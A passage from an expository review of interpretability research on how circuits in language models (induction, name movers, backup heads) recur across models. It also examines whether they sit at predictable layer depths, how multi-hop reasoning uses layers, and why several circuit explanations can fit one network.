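Models from these three families gave more similar results on a different task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 for sequences in which a hidden context determines what comes next. "Context-matching" heads represent that context, and induction heads depend on them to learn the sequence. A subset of the experiments gave largely the same results in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. In each model, ablating the context-matching heads affected both the induction heads and the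 model's accuracy.

This is better evidence for a shared pipeline than just finding both kinds of head, because it tests whether one depends on the other. It doesn't settle the disagreement with Bhardia and colleagues, who used mostly larger models and a different task. Induction is also one of the most widespread mechanisms known in transformers, so a circuit built on it is unusually likely to recur.

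*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families shared 52 to 82% of their structure, but warns that this is not enough to establish universal mechanisms. As with overlap within a single model, the range is hard to interpret without the corresponding figures for unrelated tasks and repeated searches.

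Most of these models are "dense", meaning that every token passes through all of the model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some MLPs with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters, including the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, and finds that circuits for composed tasks differ between architectures. In OLMoE, these circuits seem to be built on previous-token heads. The paper suggests that this may be true of all mixture-of-experts models of this size, but it tests only one, which is too few to tell.

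The induction and previous-token circuits nevertheless formed at similar points in training in all three models, within the first 0.3 to 2% of tokens. Previous-token attention appeared in Pythia at 2 billion tokens, about 0.7% of its training, which is in the same range. Models can therefore learn the same basic parts at similar points in training and still combine them differently. The paper argues that if the differences between architectures persist above 70 billion parameters, circuits found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4.

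### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

That is a large extrapolation from billion-parameter models. The evidence that comes closest to bridging the gap is a case study of one model:

| Mechanism | Families | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads across seeds | Pythia | 14 to 410 million |
| IOI stages through training | Pythia | 160 million to 2.8 billion |
| Successor heads | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 | 31 million to 12 billion |
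| Number comparison | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | 1.7 to 9 billion |
| Hidden contexts (replications) | Gemma, Llama, SmolLM, Qwen | 0.6 to 3 billion |
| Composed tasks | Three models, including OLMoE | About 1 billion |
| Multiple-choice answers | Chinchilla | 70 billion |

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads each. The task came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller versions could not name the right letter even when the question only asked which option matched a given word, so they have no working circuit for this ability to compare with Chinchilla's.

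Lieberum and colleagues left aside how the model knows the answer and studied how it finds the corresponding letter, using six topics on which it did well. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The main route has two steps:

1. Content-gatherer heads, of which head 24.18 is the clearest example, attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the end.
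2. "Correct letter" heads use this information in their queries, attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

This resembles how GPT-2 medium, a model about 200 times smaller, solves Colored Objects using content gatherers and movers. The roles and the type of composition match, but the information passed between the heads might differ. Chinchilla also has heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct. None of these heads can solve the task alone, so part of the model's performance may come from a collection of narrow rules.

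### Where the "correct letter" explanation stops working

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to identify the information that the correct letter heads use. They split each query into its average over many prompts and a part that varies between prompts, $q_\delta$, and split each key the same way, giving $k_\delta$. The attention score is then a sum of four products, and only the product of the two varying parts, $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$, contained significant information about which letter was correct. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variation in these queries and keys, and attention calculated from them worked as well as the original. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these directions represented "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should find the second option whether its label is B, P or 2.

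They tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when the labels were random capital letters, attention from the three directions recovered only a third to half of the loss. The directions therefore seem to represent partly position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A, B, C and D.

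With the labels 1 to 4, the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. Chinchilla did poorly on these prompts, so this is partly a failure of the model, but a general mechanism for finding the Nth item should still have selected the right number. In an informal check, the information that the heads would copy looked intact at the numbers, but the heads barely attended to those positions, which suggests that their queries no longer matched the keys there.

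Lieberum and colleagues also described what the heads do in a few lines of pseudocode, which find the correct item's number and copy its label. They consider this useful as a rough account of the circuit, but it would not predict how the heads handle unusual labels such as "12CD". Predicting that would require the actual vectors, because the vectors for differently labelled second items point in similar directions but vary in strength.

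## Whether mechanisms sit at stable layer depths

If each kind of head always appeared at about the same depth, researchers could use a circuit found in a small model to work out where to look in a large one. Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers usually compare them by relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the model's total. Several studies find that layers at similar relative depths hold similar information. There is less evidence on whether a particular head also has a predictable place, and that evidence is less favourable.

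### Order and position

Composition alone constrains depth only weakly, because a head that uses another head's output must be in a later layer, but any later layer will do. The longest chain in the IOI circuit has four attention steps, from previous-token heads to name movers. There are $\binom{12}{4} = 495$ ways to place four such steps in order in a 12-layer model, and $\binom{48}{4} = 194{,}580$ in a 48-layer model. In either model, the last step could be as early as the fourth layer or as late as the final one.

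A claim about relative depth is much more specific. GPT-2 small has name movers in layer 9, counting from 0 to 11, which is a relative depth of 9/11. The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, so the counterpart of such a head should be near layer 38:

$$\frac{9}{11} \times 47 \approx 38.5.$$

This prediction still has to be tested, since nothing about composition requires it to be true. It is also only approximate, because one layer of the small model corresponds to about four layers of the large one, so any layer from 36 to 41 would fit. Other rules predict different layers. If a larger model ran the same steps in the same layers and then added more, the head would still be in layer 9. If the head stayed the same distance from the output, it would be in layer 45.

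Stage-level claims about depth concern the general type of processing at some depth, for example that models work out grammar before meaning. Component-level claims concern where a particular head or MLP block sits. A circuit found in one model helps to locate its counterpart in another only if the component-level claim is true, but most of the evidence is about stages.

### The pipeline in BERT

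The idea of a fixed sequence of stages became popular with BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examines whether BERT's layers follow the order of older language software, which labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out its meaning. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors.

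They located each of eight labelling tasks in two ways. First, a probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ itself, so a large weight marks a useful layer. Second, a series of probes had access to one more layer each time, and $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ was the improvement from adding layer $\ell$. Each method gives an average layer for the task:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s^{(\ell)}, \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

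In both methods, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. The most important layers for a task were also at roughly the same relative depth in both versions, which Tenney and colleagues call a "stretching effect".

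The two methods agree much less about position than about order. In the 24-layer model, the improvement for many tasks came mostly in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that simple cues are enough to label many examples in early layers and that only the hard ones need later layers. So even for one task in one model, the depth depends on whether we mean the layer where most examples become solvable or the layers where the information is easiest to use.

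The order is also an average, and Tenney and colleagues report that individual sentences often depart from it. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once later layers represented it as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The decision about meaning came before the final decision about the type of name, which reverses the usual order.

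Some researchers doubt that the pipeline order holds even on average. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this study and a similar one in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, which also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, they found regularities stronger than those tied to layers. They suggest that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

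### Similar layers in different models

The best-known list of stages for models that predict the next token comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024). *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence et al., 2026) summarises it as four stages: the model first combines tokens into larger units, then builds features, gathers these into candidate predictions, and finally suppresses irrelevant features to arrive at an answer.

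Curth and colleagues' own results fit this sequence. They gave models from five model families short stories about relatives, ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. In every model, kinship words such as "grandson" and "niece" had a very high combined probability from about two thirds of the way through the layers. The depth was consistent within most model families but varied between them, and was shallowest in Phi-4 and deepest in the Qwen2.5 models.

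Training can also move the stage. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. Family words became readable at much earlier layers when every weight was updated, especially in the larger models, but the depth stayed about the same with only small changes to the attention weights. The architecture therefore does not fix the stage at two thirds of the model's depth, although ordinary training often puts it there.

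Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made the broadest comparison, with 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They ran 2,048 texts from the web through each model and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. For each text $x$ in the set $D$, they found the $k = 10$ texts whose vectors were most similar to its own, $U_k(x, f)$, where $f$ is a particular layer of a particular model. The similarity of two layers $f$ and $g$ is the share of these neighbours that they have in common:

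$$\frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| U_k(x,f) \cap U_k(x,g) \right|.$$

By chance, two layers would share about 0.5% of their nearest neighbours. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of the Llama model had ten different neighbours, six of which it shared with layer 40 of the Gemma model. Which texts count as similar therefore depends on depth, and two companies' models pass through similar states in a similar order.

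For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other layers, by a statistically reliable margin. But this test uses a loose definition of "corresponding". If one model has $n$ layers and the other has $m$, with $n \geq m$, layer $j$ of the shallower model corresponds to every layer from $j$ to $j + n - m$ of the deeper one. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so each Mistral layer corresponds to 49 Llama layers. Passing the test therefore shows a broad trend but is only weak evidence about exact position. Wolfram and Schein also found that the single most similar layer was never far from the proportional depth, which is better evidence about position.

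The early layers of different models do not correspond in exact proportion to model depth. When Wolfram and Schein compared models of very different sizes, the first 15 to 20 layers matched almost one to one, while the middle layers of the larger model corresponded to fewer layers in the smaller one. Proportional matching would pair layer 10 of Mistral-7B with about layer 25 of Llama-3.1-70B, but one-to-one matching would pair it with layer 10. They suggest that every model has to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more optional work that a small model can compress. If so, relative depth is a poor guide to the location of early heads, possibly including previous-token and duplicate-token heads.

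The pattern also depends on the text. When the text was random strings of characters, layers of different models still gave the strings similar neighbours, but the most similar layers were no longer at corresponding depths. Early and late layers all grouped strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers of different models had little in common. When one model was given English books and the other German translations, the pattern was still present but weak.

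Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M in *Towards Universality*. Mamba's architecture replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and the best match for a feature in Pythia's layer $l$ was usually near Mamba's layer $2l$, which is about the same relative depth.

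This is weaker evidence for relative depth than it seems, because the two models have about the same number of parameters outside their embeddings, so two Mamba layers are about as large as one Pythia layer. A feature that appears after the same amount of processing in both models would therefore also be at layer $2l$ in Mamba. The comparison shows that similar features form in the same order in two architectures, but it doesn't show what happens when a model gets deeper.

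Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested that more directly. They took Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. The error of a map from layer $m$ to layer $l$ was

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}.$$

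The maps' error was lowest between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. They compared only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time, and they say the result needs checking on other models, including deeper ones.

### Why this does not locate a head

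All these comparisons use the residual stream, so they show what has accumulated by a given layer but not which layer added it. Suppose one model identifies the repeated name in layer 4 and another model of the same depth does so in layer 7. From layer 8 onwards, both residual streams contain the result. Comparing the two models at layer 8 would show a match, even though the heads that identify the name are three layers apart.

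A single head also has little influence on these measures. If a head adds a vector at right angles to the stream and 1% as long, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.01^2}$, or about 0.99995. Moving that head to another layer would hardly change which texts count as neighbours. Adjacent layers are also very similar. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between one layer's stream and the next was often close to 1. If a measure can barely distinguish layer 37 from layer 38, we can't use it to work out which of them contains the name mover.

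To test a component-level claim, one has to find heads by what they do and then compare their positions. Circuit studies rarely set out to do this, but some of them report enough layer numbers for a rough check:

| Role | Known position | Second model | Predicted layer | Found in layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition heads | GPT-2 small, layers 7 and 8 of 12 | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers | 15 to 17 | 12 and 13 |
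| Name movers | GPT-2 small, layers 9 and 10 of 12 | Pythia-160M, 12 layers | 9 and 10 | 4, for part of training |
| Content gatherers | GPT-2 medium, layers 11 and 12 of 24 | Chinchilla, 80 layers | 38 to 41 | 24, for the clearest example |
| Heads that write the result of comparing two numbers | Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 of 36 | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | 18 or 19 | 17 |

The prediction is close for the two Qwen models, misses by a few layers for the two GPT-2 models, and is far off when the models come from different families. The sample is tiny, and some cases are weaker evidence than others. Pythia-160M may well have had other name movers in deeper layers, and the content gatherers in Chinchilla and GPT-2 medium worked on different tasks. But a mechanism's position can shift even when the model, the data and the role stay the same, as it did for the successor heads of Pythia-160M during training.

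So a researcher looking for name movers in a 48-layer GPT-2 might reasonably start near layer 38. Finding none there would be weak evidence that the model has none. If a head at that depth attends to names, that would also be weak evidence that it is a name mover.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Experiments that remove or reorder layers, several of which Csordás and colleagues cite, suggest that a layer often doesn't rely on the one just before it, so its exact position may matter less. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except at the first and last layers. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its MMLU score, although it got worse at mathematics.

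The residual stream helps to explain this tolerance. When researchers delete a layer, later heads still read the same directions in the stream, so a pipeline can keep working after many changes in position. Swapping layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small should do little damage to the main IOI chain, because both layers contain name movers that do not depend on each other. Swapping layers 8 and 9 should do more damage, because layer 8 contains S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers in layer 9. An average over ordinary text would probably not reveal this difference, because few sentences require the IOI circuit.

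Csordás and colleagues measured dependence between layers more closely in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. They skipped layer $s$ and recorded how much this changed what each later layer $l$ adds to the stream. If $\Delta_l$ is the normal addition and $\bar\Delta_l$ the addition after the skip, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}.$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, although it changed the current prediction about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on its own results, while the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction.

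This seems to conflict with the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that depend on them are all in the second half of a 12-layer model. One possible explanation is that an 80-layer model has more room to finish such steps early. Another is that the measure compares whole layers, so a strong connection between two heads could be a small part of what their layers add. In a separate test of direct effects between pairs of layers, Csordás and colleagues found isolated strong connections, including some that look like induction heads, and the connected layers were not always close together.

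Even the boundary between two broad stages can fall at different depths in models of one family. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to process each token independently, and the model starts combining information across tokens only at about layer 40 of 64. The smaller Qwen 3 models were more like Llama, where this change comes about halfway through the layers.

### Whether longer chains use later layers

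Sequential composition also implies that questions with more steps ("hops") should use more layers. If a question requires two facts and the second lookup needs the result of the first, the second lookup must happen in a later layer, at least when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

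$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

A layer's importance here means how much skipping it affects later tokens. The test prompts came from MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together, and MATH, whose mathematics problems are graded by difficulty. The depth score did not increase with the number of hops or with difficulty. A second test replaced a token's vector with an uninformative average after a given layer, to find how far into the model the token is still needed. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the middle of the model, including those needed only for the later steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that no composition was happening.

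They used 20 examples per level for the depth score. With two groups of 20, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.89$$

standard deviations, so a moderate increase from one level to the next could easily go unnoticed. A steady trend over several levels would be easier to detect, and they did not see one in any of the Llama and Qwen models they tested.

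Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion from tasks ranging from everyday language to competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers than their base models did. They may do better because they write out intermediate results and read them back, which gives them more steps without using more layers per token.

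Curth and colleagues designed their family stories partly as a reply to earlier work, whose measures they think could have missed a change because the difficulty levels were loose and the scores were averaged over many tokens. For example, if only one token in a ten-token answer requires a second hop, and that token uses 12 extra layers, the average rises by only 1.2 layers. In the family stories, the number of hops runs from 2 to 10 and the answer is always a single token.

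These conditions produced some evidence that depth does adapt. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for every length. Patching showed that information about a relationship also moved to later tokens in earlier layers when the story was longer. Longer chains therefore seem to use more layers partly by starting earlier, which a depth score based on later layers would miss.

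Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is limited. Many of the models did badly on the task, the patching used at most 30 examples per condition, and one of the patching patterns disappeared in stories with more varied relationships. The clearest results came from models fine-tuned on the task with all weights trainable, where accuracy on harder stories rose in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability. They also did worse on stories longer than those in their training, possibly because they had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones.

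Csordás and colleagues found something similar. When they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use deeper layers, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce this pattern. Transformers can therefore learn to put successive steps in successive layers, though ordinary training on text seems to encourage it only weakly.

Another possibility is that many models don't carry out the hops. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested two-hop lookup with both facts in the prompt. The model had to follow a link from one person to another and then give a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. With no other text in the prompt, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within five points of chance, even though training used up to a trillion tokens. Those transformers reached about 50%, and most of the gain disappeared with 500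 tokens of background text. All these models are far smaller than current commercial models and had less training, so the result doesn't show what commercial models can do. Still, a flat depth score may reflect missing composition, in which case it isn't evidence of where composition happens in models that manage it.

### Steps that come too late

A model may also complete the first hop at the wrong layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) that copies a token's vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the vector passes through the layers between them a second time. This "back-patching" improves performance on multi-hop questions.

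The natural explanation, as the title suggests, is that the intermediate answer enters the residual stream only after the layers that could look up the next fact have run. Patching it back to an earlier layer lets those layers use it. Merullo and colleagues suspected a similar delay in GPT-2 medium on the Colored Objects task.

If this explanation is right, a component's layer matters a great deal within one model, even though it carries over poorly to others. A trained head or MLP block can only act on information that has arrived by its own layer, so an intermediate answer computed late may arrive after the layers that could use it. A circuit diagram can therefore show the right components in the right order and still not be enough to predict when the circuit works, because it leaves out how many layers remain after each step.

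### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

Liu and colleagues asked whether models also reach intermediate results before the answer in chains longer than the two-hop route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, and analysed only questions for which the model got both the whole chain and each single fact right.

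To see when an entity becomes readable, they used Patchscopes. This method takes a vector from one layer of the original run and inserts it into a separate prompt that invites the model to describe it. If the description mentions Texas, the vector contained information about Texas. They recorded the earliest layer at which this worked. For Llama3-8B, before any filtering of noisy descriptions, the averages were:

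| Hops in the question | First intermediate entity, at the subject token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.61 | layer 10.11 |
| 3 | layer 4.08 | layer 4.64 |
| 4 | layer 5.61 | layer 4.24 |

The intermediate entity appears well before the answer on two-hop questions, as a pipeline requires, but on four-hop questions the answer appears first, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token of the four-hop questions, the order is completely reversed: the answer is readable at layer 4.24 on average, the third intermediate entity at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43.

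They propose that the model recalls many related entities at once in its early layers, guided by the words of the question, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. A chain of hops would then be the most likely path through this process rather than a fixed procedure. They also suggest that earlier studies supported strict chains because those studies mostly used two-hop questions and fixed templates.

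The inversion is good evidence that the first layer where a result is readable is not always the layer where the model derives it from the previous step. It is weaker evidence that the model skips the steps. The answer to a four-hop question may often be a country or language that the wording alone makes likely, so a rough guess could be readable at layer 4 even if the model confirms it mostly through a slower chain of steps.

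Liu and colleagues' causal test gave different results in GPT-J and Llama3-8B. They corrupted the activations at one token in one layer and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama3-8B, the same corruption did much less damage than corrupting the subject. The early answer therefore seems to matter in GPT-J, the weaker model, but it has much less influence on the output in Llama3-8B, where it appears even before the first intermediate entity.

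This analysis also excludes the many questions that the models answered incorrectly. Among questions for which it knew every fact, Llama3-8B correctly answered 275 of 672 four-hop questions (41%), compared with 59% of two-hop questions. GPT-J correctly answered 19% and 44%, respectively. An average layer for the successful questions therefore describes a minority of the four-hop cases, and it may mix questions solved through a chain with questions answered by association. If half of the successful questions resolved at layer 4 and half at layer 20, the average would be layer 12, even though none resolved there.

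## Backup components and multiple valid circuits

A pipeline explanation may not be the only correct one, even for a fixed model, task and set of prompts. The model may contain backup components that take over when researchers remove the ones in the diagram, so the mechanism changes during the experiment. Several explanations with different edges, or even different algorithms, may also fit the same intact model, and the usual tests may not distinguish between them.

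### Removing the name movers

The three name movers of the IOI circuit have eight backups, which mostly become active when those three are missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small by setting head outputs to zero. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone, as expected of redundant components.

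Other research has found the same kind of compensation elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called it the Hydra effect, because another component took over when they ablated an important head or layer. The name suggests a spare part that waits for a failure, but the IOI figures show that this is only some of what happens. Gong and colleagues calculated how much each group of heads directly adds to the logit difference:

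| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups add 1.11 more than before, which replaces less than half of what the name movers supplied. The other heads change by slightly more, mainly because they stop suppressing the correct name. The negative name movers probably account for much of this change, because they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. This can happen without any head having learned a backup role.

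### Repair without backups

Normalisation can also partly make up for a missing head. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose one head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and removing it makes the stream 10% smaller. The remaining 3 then becomes 3/0.9, or about 3.33. The logit difference therefore falls by about 0.67 instead of 1, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged.

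Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified this rescaling as one source of self-repair. Another is "anti-erasure", in which later neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output cancel less when the head is missing. To measure how much rescaling contributes to the IOI backups, Gong and colleagues recorded the normalisation factors of the intact model and reused them after removing the name movers. The backups still showed 81% of their usual growth in importance, so rescaling explains about a fifth of that growth. This figure applies only to these eight heads.

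Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. If nothing had compensated for the name movers, it should have fallen almost to zero. By this measure, the response of the documented backups accounts for only about a quarter of the repair. The true share may be higher, because other heads may have compensated for the frozen backups too. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains.

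### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

A backup can be invisible to any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple example in which the output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a\,]\,w.$$

Here $w$ is the push towards the right answer, $a$ is the backup's activation, which is normally 1, and $q$ is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are removed. When $q = 1$, the term containing $a$ vanishes. Ablating the backup then changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is also zero, so the backup looks the same as a component that does nothing. When $q = 0$, the backup supplies all of $w$.

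Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice. It ablates the head in the intact model, then ablates it again after removing a chosen set $S$ of primary heads, and scores the head by how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $z_M$ stands for the logits after removing the set $M$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives to each token, and then averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term prevents heads that were important all along from dominating the ranking.

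Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as $S$, ranked the other 141 heads, and checked where the eight documented backups placed. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is about 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking of heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
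| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Even with a high AUC, heads that aren't backups can rank near the top, because there are only eight backups among 133 other heads. The top eight heads include only four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include about six. Ranking heads by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference puts all eight in the top 20. The ranking depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

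The actual backups are also easier to detect than the one in the proof. They add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and they attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads. Ranking heads by that attention alone identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.96, without removing any heads. But a researcher must already know which attention pattern to look for, whereas conditional co-ablation needs only a list of primary heads.

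The list of eight backups may be incomplete. When Gong and colleagues froze their own top eight after removing the name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the documented eight. Some heads counted as mistakes in the ranking may therefore contribute to the repair.

### Other models and mechanisms

No other model has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads from each model, then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, and measured the damage on repeated random text. In every model, the damage was greater than with ten randomly chosen heads instead. The damage was 1.9 times as great in Pythia-160M, 6.6 times in Pythia-410M, 2.9 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 22.5 times in Qwen2.5-7B. These ratios show no clear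 trend with model size.

Random heads are a weak baseline, however. Ablating heads ranked by their ablation effect in the intact model did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and so did ablating the next-strongest induction heads. The experiment shows that other heads support induction after the strongest ones are removed, but those heads may have been active before the ablation.

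A more direct test of repair gave weak results. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of IOI or induction component from GPT-2 small and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The correlation between this contribution and the head's conditional score averaged 0.12. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, but 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. There is good evidence that the method finds many of the backups in the IOI circuit, but much less evidence that it can find backups in general.

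Two different sets of heads can also pass the same completeness test, and the set with the better score can match the known backups less closely. To test completeness, Gong and colleagues started with an IOI circuit without backups and measured how far its response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight heads ranked only by their effect after the name movers were removed reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those eight was a documented backup.

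### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Counting all the explanations that pass such tests requires trying every one, which is possible only in a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by trying every combination of neurons and connections, deleting the rest and checking whether the network still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted all its activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

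They also started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that carry it out. One formula for XOR is "$a$ or $b$, but not both", whose intermediate results are ($a$ OR $b$) and ($a$ AND $b$). Another is "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". If both inputs are 1, the formulas give the same answer, but the intermediate results are both 1 in the first and both 0 in the second.

Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on this network using interchange interventions, which change an intermediate result in the algorithm and in the neurons together. They counted a match only if the two outputs agreed every time. Both algorithms passed, and between them they matched the network in 159 different ways. Interventions on intermediate results are usually the best evidence for a pipeline, so these multiple matches are a more serious problem than the large number of circuits.

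The raw counts are probably higher than the real variety. If a neuron does nothing useful, circuits with and without it can both be perfect, and the search counts them separately. The task also has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise, so it places few constraints on the explanation. But neither point explains how two algorithms could both pass the intervention test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model has far more components than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

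### Searching for a different circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their circuits must work with every other edge set to zero, which is stricter than leaving average or corrupted activations in place. (They call such circuits "sheaves".)

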